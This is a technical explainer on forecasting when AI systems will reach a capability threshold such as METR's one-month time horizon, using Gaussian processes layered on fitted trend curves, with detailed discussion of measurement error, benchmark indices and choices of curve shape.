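# Forecasting when AI will cross a capability threshold with Gaussian processes and trend curves

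## What the forecast asks and how a Gaussian process answers it

Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) predict the year in which AI systems will first be able to do some specified thing. One common method is to take a scale on which researchers have scored AI models for several years, fit a curve to the scores, and extend the curve to the level of interest. That level is the threshold, and the crossing date is the first date on which the tracked quantity reaches it. A Gaussian process (GP), which is a statistical model for curves of uncertain shape, can then describe how far progress may stray from the fitted curve and for how long. This turns the forecast into a probability distribution over crossing dates.

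### A question about a date

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, considered when an AI agent would first complete a software task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. The milestone is a stand-in for AI systems that could produce large economic value, or do catastrophic harm, on their own. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%.

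A straight line on a logarithmic scale gives a quick answer. According to the post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019 but every four months since 2024, and the faster pace leads to 167-hour tasks by the end of 2027. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a newer estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If the horizon stood at 32 hours in mid-November 2026, the threshold would be log₂(167/32) ≈ 2.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the horizon would cross it around the start of September 2027, a little earlier than the post's date. At seven months per doubling, it would cross in April 2028.

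Both dates depend on uncertain numbers. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks, and Todd inferred the 30 to 40 hours from an internal index at the AI company Anthropic. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports both fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. The slope is at least as uncertain. When METR first extrapolated the faster trend, it had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so it expressed low confidence in the result.

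Forecasting the probability P(T ≤ t) that the crossing date T falls on or before each date t is more useful than giving a single best guess for T. Someone who needs safeguards in place before the crossing will care most about the probability of an early crossing, which a single date doesn't show.

The probabilities of the possible crossing dates need not add up to one, because the threshold may never be crossed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data, without a GP, and predicts that capability will level off in the near future. If it levels off below 167 hours, there is no crossing date. METR objects that the data show no slowdown, and that the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The rapid progress in METR's November update also counts against an early plateau.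 But if a ceiling cannot be located from early data, one between 32 and 167 hours cannot be ruled out either, so the forecast has to include some probability that the threshold is never crossed.

The crossing date also applies only to METR's scale, not to work in general. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times longer than the tasks AI completes at that rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those it completes at Google. An AI could pass a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks well before anyone would trust it with a month of ordinary engineering.

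### The model in words and symbols

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. A random draw from it is a whole curve, and the curve's values at any finite set of dates are jointly normal. In the setting of this forecast the model has two equations:

f(t) = m(t) + g(t)

yᵢ = f(tᵢ) + εᵢ

Here f(t) is the true level of capability at date t, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in hours, so one unit is one doubling and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The function m is the parametric trend, a curve fixed by a few numbers such as an intercept and a slope. It is the GP's prior mean, the curve the distribution is centred on before any data are included. The deviation g, the gap between the true curve and the trend, is a GP with mean zero. The observed score yᵢ differs from f by noise εᵢ, which is normal with variance σ² and independent across observations.

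A lucky run on the test tasks is noise and doesn't help predict the next model. If every company's models improve faster than the trend for a year, that is a deviation, and it should change the forecast for the months that follow. Some errors are neither, such as a systematic error in the task times, which shifts the whole trend up or down. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes how long METR's tasks take people. A systematic error in those times moved all the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the crossing date by about five months.

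The kernel carries the assumptions about g. It is the function k(t, t′) that gives the covariance between the GP's values at two dates. The most common choice is the squared exponential, also known as the radial basis function:

k(t, t′) = s² exp(−(t − t′)² / 2ℓ²)

The parameter s is the typical size of a deviation, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how long deviations stay correlated. Under this kernel, deviations have a correlation of 0.61 when they are one length scale apart and 0.14 when they are two apart.

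If we plot twenty random draws of g from 2019 to 2030, with the trend as the horizontal zero line, the length scale determines how often they cross it. With a length scale of three years, a curve crosses about once in nine years on average, so many stay above or below the trend for most of the chart. With a length scale of one month, a curve crosses about four times a year. At any given date, roughly two thirds of the curves lie within s of the zero line. The covariance depends only on the gap between two dates, a property called stationarity, so without date labels we couldn't tell whether a stretch of curve came from 2020 or 2029. Stationarity applies only to g, since f climbs with the trend, and it rules out a future in which deviations from the trend become larger or change faster than they used to.

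Data thin out the curves. Keep only those that pass close to the observed scores, and they bunch together through the years with data, then fan out after the last observation until they fill the original band again. The surviving curves are the posterior distribution, and for a known m it has an exact formula. Let **y** be the list of observed scores, **m** the trend's values on the same dates, K the matrix of kernel values between every pair of those dates, and **c**(t) the list of kernel values between date t and each of them. Then f(t) is normal with

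mean: m(t) + **c**(t)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (**y** − **m**)

variance: k(t, t) − **c**(t)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **c**(t)

*Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors* (Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2020) gives these formulas for a prior mean of zero, and *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of correction around a nonzero mean. The term **y** − **m** contains the observed deviations from the prior mean. The inverse matrix turns them into weights and discounts scores that are close together in time, because those partly repeat one another. The variance does not contain **y**, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the width of the band depends on when the observations were made, not on their values.

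In an invented example of this correction, the trend is at 16 hours in mid-November 2026 and doubles every four months, while the newest model scores 32 hours, one doubling above it. The example ignores noise and earlier data, and sets s to one doubling and ℓ to 1.5 years. The trend alone reaches the 167-hour threshold at the end of December 2027. In the GP's forecast, the extra doubling fades gradually, so the central forecast reaches the threshold earlier, in the second half of September 2027. The standard deviation at that point is about half a doubling.

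In the same case, the forecast's standard deviation never exceeds s, which is one doubling, no matter how far ahead the forecast extends. This is a weakness, because doubling times of four and seven months lead to levels almost four doublings apart after three years. Treating m as known leaves out the largest source of error, so a usable forecast must also allow for uncertainty in the trend's coefficients.

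The model also assigns no probability to the threshold never being crossed, because a rising line plus a stationary deviation eventually crosses every threshold. A forecaster who thinks a plateau is plausible has to build it into the mean function m, for instance as an S-curve with a ceiling, or set aside a separate share of probability for it.

### Why the prior mean cannot be zero

Most applications of GPs do not include a trend in the prior mean. Corani and colleagues explain that the mean is commonly set to zero because nobody knows beforehand whether the series will lie above or below its average at a given point. This does little harm between observations, where nearby data dominate the forecast, but the data's influence fades beyond the last observation. They note that a GP with a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1.5 years can forecast about 1.5 years ahead before it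 reverts to the prior mean.

For capability data, that reversion produces nonsense. Consider a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1.5 years and a prior mean of zero on a log₂ scale, which corresponds to one hour. Given a single noiseless score of 32 hours in November 2026, its central forecast is about 8 hours for May 2028 and about 1.6 hours for November 2029. With a full series of scores, the forecast may rise for some months before it falls. Subtracting the historical average before fitting, as is usual, makes the forecast fall back to the average of past horizons instead, which is still lower than today's. A longer length scale delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

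The central forecast may therefore never reach 167 hours, though individual sample curves can still reach it by chance. If s is three doublings, a curve has about a 0.7% probability of lying above the threshold on any given date in the far future. A distribution of crossing dates built from these chance crossings would reflect the kernel's random variation and hardly anything about AI.

Lin and colleagues point out that stationary kernels are poorly suited to prediction outside the range of the data. Their example is the learning curve of a single model in training, which rises quickly and then flattens in a way no stationary kernel captures. The forecaster therefore has to include the trend explicitly, in the kernel or in the prior mean. Corani and colleagues add a linear term to the kernel, and a GP with only that linear kernel is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression. Putting the trend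 in the prior mean lets the forecaster choose any shape, including a curve that bends upward or one with a ceiling.

### Fitted lines and expert judgement

Without g, the model is an ordinary curve fit, as is METR's own trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes how METR first estimates a time horizon for each AI model and then regresses the logarithm of the horizon on release date by least squares. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the first step doesn't use release dates. The exponential growth is a pattern observed in the results, and the measurement method doesn't force it.

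Ordinary regression assumes that each model's deviation from the trend line is independent of the others. If six releases in a row land above the line, it treats them as six unrelated deviations, and its forecast for next month returns to the line. It also treats them as six independent pieces of evidence about the slope, which makes the error bars too narrow if one shared cause lifted all six. A GP allows for that shared cause. The two methods differ most in practice within one or two length scales of the last observation, a range that includes a threshold nine to seventeen months away if the length scale is about a year. Much further out, the deviation has faded, and the two methods give the same central forecast for the same trend.

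Searches of preprints and the web turned up no published AI forecast that puts a GP around a parametric trend, though one may exist. Most published forecasts use the curve alone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a least-squares line to the log 80% time horizons of ten GPT models, out of the 32 models in METR's data, and extends it to the end of 2030. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates a combined capability score linearly, an approach it describes as naive, and forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

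Where such forecasts express uncertainty, it is uncertainty about the curve. Some resample the data and refit the curve many times. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses Bayesian estimation and fits four curves that describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares candidate curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. None of these methods allows the true path to drift away from the chosen curve for a year and then return. A GP can model that drift, but it does not settle which of the four curves to use, and for a distant threshold that choice probably matters more than the drift.

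Some evidence from other fields suggests that a GP can beat simpler methods. Corani and colleagues tested theirs, with the linear term in the kernel, on more than 2,600 monthly and quarterly series from two forecasting competitions, looking 18 months or eight quarters ahead. It matched or beat two standard automatic methods on almost every measure, but only when the kernel's parameters had informative priors, which the researchers learned from 350 other series. Without those priors, it did clearly worse than both methods. AI forecasting may have the same problem, because its series are shorter than most of those in the test and there is no stock of similar series from which to learn priors.

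Some forecasts rely on expert judgement instead of a formal model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken one year before. Framing the question differently can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

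Individual forecasters often combine judgement with a trend line. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might recently have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the forecast already seemed much too conservative to Cotra. Cotra estimated the deviation from the trend intuitively. A GP would derive it from a stated kernel, which other people can inspect and dispute, but would not account for what a forecaster may have heard about models still in training.

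## The data: capability scores, compute and loss

A GP takes the scores and their noise variance as given, but on most capability scales both come from an earlier statistical fit. METR infers time horizons from thousands of passes and failures on software tasks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, infers its capability index from scores on dozens of benchmarks. The choices researchers make in those fits can move a crossing date by months.

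### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's version 1.1 suite has 228 software tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, which take people from about a second to about 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives examples that take 3 seconds (picking the shell script out of four files), 9 minutes (fixing the input files of a molecular simulation) and 8 hours (making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster). METR times experienced programmers on each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them.

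Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ(·) is the logistic function, not the noise level σ of the GP. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR shows in a March 2026 research note that the horizon at success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which is h(1/4)^(1/β) at 80%. In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

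METR computes a confidence interval by randomly resampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The errors are roughly multiplicative, which is one reason to give the GP the logarithm of the horizon. On a log scale, a factor-of-two error in either direction is the same size, one doubling, whether the horizon is two seconds, as for GPT-2 in 2019, or many hours.

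But equal steps on the logarithmic scale are not always equally hard. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line on this scale. Nguyen and Fithian instead fit a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in their data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. It mainly changed the estimated horizons of models from the GPT-4 era and barely changed those of the strongest models.

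In the corrected horizons, progress through the flat stretch looks like a burst, which a GP would treat as a deviation from the trend. METR's published horizons largely avoid this because they almost coincide with a rescaled version of the models' underlying ability (R² = 0.996), so they may suit a smooth trend better than the corrected ones. The conversion back to hours is less secure, because a 167-hour threshold lies well beyond the longest tasks and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate there.

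### The dispute over 80% horizons

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss therefore defines two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The two horizons are equal at 50% success.

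For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. The logistic fit uses every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks of a given length already flatten the curve. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either, because METR never explicitly averages over task difficulty.

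Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model with the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that the gap with Moss's results came from tasks with only an estimated length, which include about 25 of the 30 longest. Moss's model would treat errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. This is plausible because the estimates are very noisy. The alternative fits in METR's March note also tend to raise the 80% horizon, sometimes doubling it, so a tenfold overstatement looks unlikely.

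The definition still affects the forecast. With Moss's straight-line trend, the mean date for a one-month horizon at 80% success is February 2029 under the typical definition and October 2030 under the marginal one.

### Why errors grow near the top of the suite

METR's error bars used to span a factor of about two in each direction, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far wider, at 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model passes and longer ones that it fails. If the model solves many of the longest tasks, there are few failures to limit the estimate from above. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy B. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

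The shape of the curve then matters more, and very easy tasks have a surprising effect on it. In an experiment for the March note, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

METR also found a mistake of its own that worked this way. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made progress look slightly faster than it was. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

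Other choices have larger effects. The table shows some of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 and how much each would delay a forecast that starts from this one model and assumes a doubling every four months. A trend fitted to many models would move less.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Delay in crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 h | 1.7 months |
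| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop reflects how much a handful of tasks can matter. The noise correction is especially uncertain. It starts from METR's finding that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true task length. The longest estimates in a noisy list are probably too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. All these figures lie inside the published interval, though the last one is barely inside it.

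One correction raises the horizon instead of lowering it. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. When ErnestScribbler took them into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. At four months per doubling, that brings the crossing date forward by six to ten weeks. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which the reanalysis could not test. This bias would matter more for a forecast because it could change the doubling time.

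METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. METR added models to its plot until May 2026, ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had a horizon of about 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is exhausted only at 50% success and leaves plenty of room at 80%. That is true, but METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve for each model. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, as Kwa explained in METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits.

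Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, nevertheless extends the measurements with new tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some are more open-ended, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

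A new suite can also change the trend. When METR (2026) moved from version 1.0 to 1.1 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Going from 32 hours to 167 takes about 2.4 doublings, so the difference adds up to almost three months. The new value lies just inside the old confidence interval, so the change could be due to chance. A forecaster who joins the old and new series should still include an unknown offset between them, which models tested on both suites can help to estimate.

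### Giving each score its own error

The basic GP assumes that every score has the same noise variance σ². With METR's data, it is better to give each model its own variance σᵢ². The matrix σ²I in the forecast formulas then becomes a matrix N with these variances on its diagonal.

The published intervals give rough values for the noise variance. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard deviations. If it extends a factor of two each way, it is two doublings wide, so the standard deviation is 0.51 doublings and the variance is 0.26. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, so its standard deviation is 0.93 and its variance is 0.86. Suppose that a model scores one doubling above the trend, that deviations from the trend are typically one doubling, and that there are no other data. The GP then raises its estimate for that date by 1/(1 + 0.26) = 0.79 doublings with the smaller variance,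 but by only 0.54 with the larger one. A single result far above the trend should therefore move the forecast less if it comes from a saturated suite than a similar result would have two years earlier.

The published intervals are slightly too narrow for this purpose because METR treats human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. The intervals are also lopsided. The one for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it, so a normal error with the same width understates the chance that the true horizon is much longer than the estimate.

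The errors are also correlated across models, which is harder to handle. All models take the same tests, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks inflates every horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* therefore reports more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. To reflect this in a GP, a forecaster can draw a random set of tasks, re-estimate every model's horizon on that set, and repeat this many times. The covariances between the resulting log horizons go into the off-diagonal entries of N. METR's published intervals don't contain this information, because METR resamples separately for each model. Without the covariances, the GP may fit a shared measurement error as a real deviation in progress.

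### Bounded scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which a GP with normal errors handles badly. For a score of 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a normal distribution puts a 16% chance on the true value being above 100%, and any rising straight line eventually passes 100%. The size of the error also depends on the score. On a test with 100 independent questions, the standard deviation from chance alone is 5 points at a true success rate of 50%, but 1.7 points at 97%.

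The usual solution is to convert each score p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. On this scale, the standard deviations in the example become about 0.2 and 0.6, with the larger one near the ceiling. It should be larger there, because a few questions separate very different levels of ability. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite logit, so the forecaster has to leave it out or model the individual answers.

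Some tests have other limits. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to genetics, gives 25% for random guessing, and errors in about 6.5% of its questions keep legitimate scores below roughly 93%. For one of its own indices, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from each score and divides by the distance between the guessing rate and the ceiling. If we do the same with the MMLU scores that Lee lists, the gain from GPT-2 (32.4%) to GPT-3 (43.9%) is 1.15 on the logit scale, and the gain from GPT-4o (88.7%) to GPT-4.1 (90.2%) is 0.40. A gain of 1.5 points near the ceiling therefore counts for about a third as much as an earlier gain of 11.5 points. This result depends heavily on the exact ceiling, so a nearly saturated benchmark makes a poor series even after the transformation.

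The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any one benchmark by combining many of them. Its formula comes from item response theory, the statistics of school and university exams:

expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Models tested on more than one benchmark let us put those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and model B scores 88% on it, which corresponds to an ability of 2. If B scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. If model C then scores 73% on the harder benchmark, its ability is 4. We can now compare C with every model tested only on the easy benchmark, even though C was never tested on it.

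*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, with a least-squares fit to 1,324 scores. It includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if all abilities and difficulties are shifted or stretched together and the slopes are adjusted to match. The researchers fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, difficulty 0 and slope 1. The ECI uses the same method with different units.

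Ability has no upper limit on this scale, so a GP can use it without further transformation. It also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), and one unit of ability corresponds to about 5.3 doublings of the horizon. Assuming a linear trend in the index is therefore nearly the same as assuming an exponential trend in the horizon.

The index summarises each model in a single number, so it misses differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's models, for example, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a company with different strengths takes the lead, the index may jump for that reason alone. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them. Later results will correct this and may change the estimated abilities of models already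 in the series.

The study's error bars show how far a model's ability can move before the fit gets 5% worse. They are not standard deviations, so they can't be used to set a GP's noise variances either. A forecaster could estimate those variances by resampling the benchmarks and refitting the index.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Some forecasts track training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, instead of test results. The natural scale for compute is logarithmic because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and outsiders' estimates of it tend to be off by a factor rather than a fixed amount. Unlike a test score, compute has no set maximum, but it is an input to AI development, so a compute threshold does not by itself show what a model can do.

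Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further for particular uses. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. A GP should therefore model the logarithm of the distance to that floor, whose exact value is uncertain.

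OpenAI published its own loss series in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures depend on the test text and on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces), and that OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The figures also leave out everything after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so a GP fitted only to loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

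### Which models enter the series

Capability forecasts usually include only models that scored higher than every earlier one. This suits the question because the crossing date depends on the best model. But a record score is more likely than an average one to be partly due to luck, so these scores tend to lie above the true frontier.

An early outlier can also distort the slope. Suppose capability doubles every six months and five models arrive six months apart. Each score is exactly on the trend except the oldest, which is one doubling too high because of a lucky run. The second model now only ties the record and drops out of the series. A straight line through the other four gives a doubling time of about eight months. Keeping the second model would give seven and a half, so most of the error comes from the outlier and the selection makes it worse. A forecaster can account for this by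 simulating measurement errors for all models, choosing the record-setters again in every simulation, and seeing how much the slope varies.

Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways to check that its conclusions do not depend on this choice:

- **Records at release:** only models that beat all earlier ones.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
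- **Daily maximum:** the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record.
- **Daily interpolation:** the same series with straight lines between records, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

Epoch's main conclusions held under all four, but the two daily series are risky inputs for a GP. If a record stands for 100 days and the forecaster enters it as 100 observations with independent noise, the GP's uncertainty shrinks as if 100 separate tests had given the same score. Interpolated values between two records also depend on the later record, so a hindcast that used them would include information from the future. Named releases are probably the safest input for the GP, though their average level can lie below the frontier.

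Every version also dates models by their public release. METR's list has gaps because METR may measure a model long after its release or not at all. Developers have stronger models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about in its investigation of the company. The oldest finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased when METR published its report on November 5. At four months per doubling, a three-month lag puts public models three quarters of a doubling behind.

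A constant lag between internal and public models would shift every point equally and leave the slope unchanged, but a growing lag makes progress look slower than it is. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace. A forecast should therefore state whether its crossing date refers to the first model that reaches the threshold inside a company or the first that the public can use.

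Even a well-measured crossing date applies only to the tasks used to compute the score. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents succeed at 46% of internal research tasks that take people two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours on that work.

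## Choosing the trend curve

Far beyond the last observation, a stationary GP returns to its prior mean, so a forecast for a distant threshold depends mostly on the trend curve. Researchers have fitted curves of many shapes to the same capability data. The curves nearly match over the past few years, but their central dates for reaching a time horizon of 125 years range from late 2029 to never. None of the studies that fitted these curves used a GP to model deviations from them.

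### Five shapes

Here m(t) is again the trend on the base-2 logarithmic scale, u is the threshold on that scale, and t is the time since the start of the data.

| Curve | m(t) | Date at which m(t) = u | A distant threshold is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | (u − a)/b | reached at a steady pace |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c > 0 | about √((u − a)/c) for large u | reached early |
| Power law | a + bt^p | ((u − a)/b)^(1/p) | reached early if p > 1, late if p < 1 |
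| Logistic | a + L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t_m))) | none if u ≥ a + L | never reached if it lies above the ceiling |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | t₀ − b/(u − a) | reached before t₀, however high it is |

The linear curve has a constant doubling time of 1/b. Forecasters call growth superexponential if the curve bends upward on this scale, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, and subexponential if it bends downward.

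Suppose a forecaster raises the threshold so that it is twice as many doublings above the starting level a as before. The linear curve takes twice as long to reach it. A quadratic takes about 1.4 times as long once its squared term dominates, and a power law with p = 1.5 takes 1.6 times as long. On the hyperbolic curve, a crossing two years before t₀ moves to one year before t₀. The logistic curve may cross the original threshold but never reach the new one.

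The same name can also refer to different curves, depending on the scale. On a log scale, a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon speeds up at first and slows down later. One fitted to the horizon in hours looks like a straight line on that scale at first and then flattens, so it can never show an acceleration.

### When each doubling takes less time

Some forecasters describe superexponential growth by how much each doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes a fraction r less than the one before, then all of them together take

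T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T/r

If the first doubling takes T = 6 months and each later one takes r = 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take (T/r)(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) months, so infinitely many fit into T/r = 60 months. This curve is closely related to the hyperbolic curve, because the horizon grows without limit as the 60-month date approaches.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this form to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. In its three scenarios, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon such a coder needs is one month to 1,200 years of human work,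 with a median of ten years. The table shows how long each scenario takes to get there from those starting values, without the forecast's allowances for cost or for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | 10% shorter each time | Constant | 10% longer each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 28 months | 42 months | 65 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
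| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

Lifland's requirement is uncertain by a factor of 14,400. That uncertainty spreads the crossing date over more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but over only 13 months if it shrinks with each doubling. With shrinking doubling times, the height of the threshold therefore hardly matters, and the crossing date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the shrinkage r. For example, reaching a ten-year horizon takes 51 months if r is 5% and 28 months if r is 15%.

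There is little evidence for setting r. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) raises the same problem with a later model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In that model, changing a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, can move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The formula also becomes unrealistic before it reaches its limit. In the shrinking scenario, the thirtieth doubling takes about six days, which is less time than developers need to train and release a new model. A forecaster who uses this curve should probably set a minimum doubling time.

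### Why the data fit several curves

A bend in the trend is hard to see in a few years of data. If the doubling time fell from six months to four over three years, progress would speed up by half, but on the log scale the curve would depart from the best straight line by only a quarter of a doubling at each end of the period and an eighth in the middle. A typical METR score has a standard error of about half a doubling, so the bend is smaller than the noise in a single point. Five years after the data end, however, the line and the curve are almost seven doublings apart, a factor of about 120.

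*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* gives an example of this noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was clearly better than GPT-4 (March 2023), but METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially. Because models share much of their measurement error, comparisons between them are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as METR points out.

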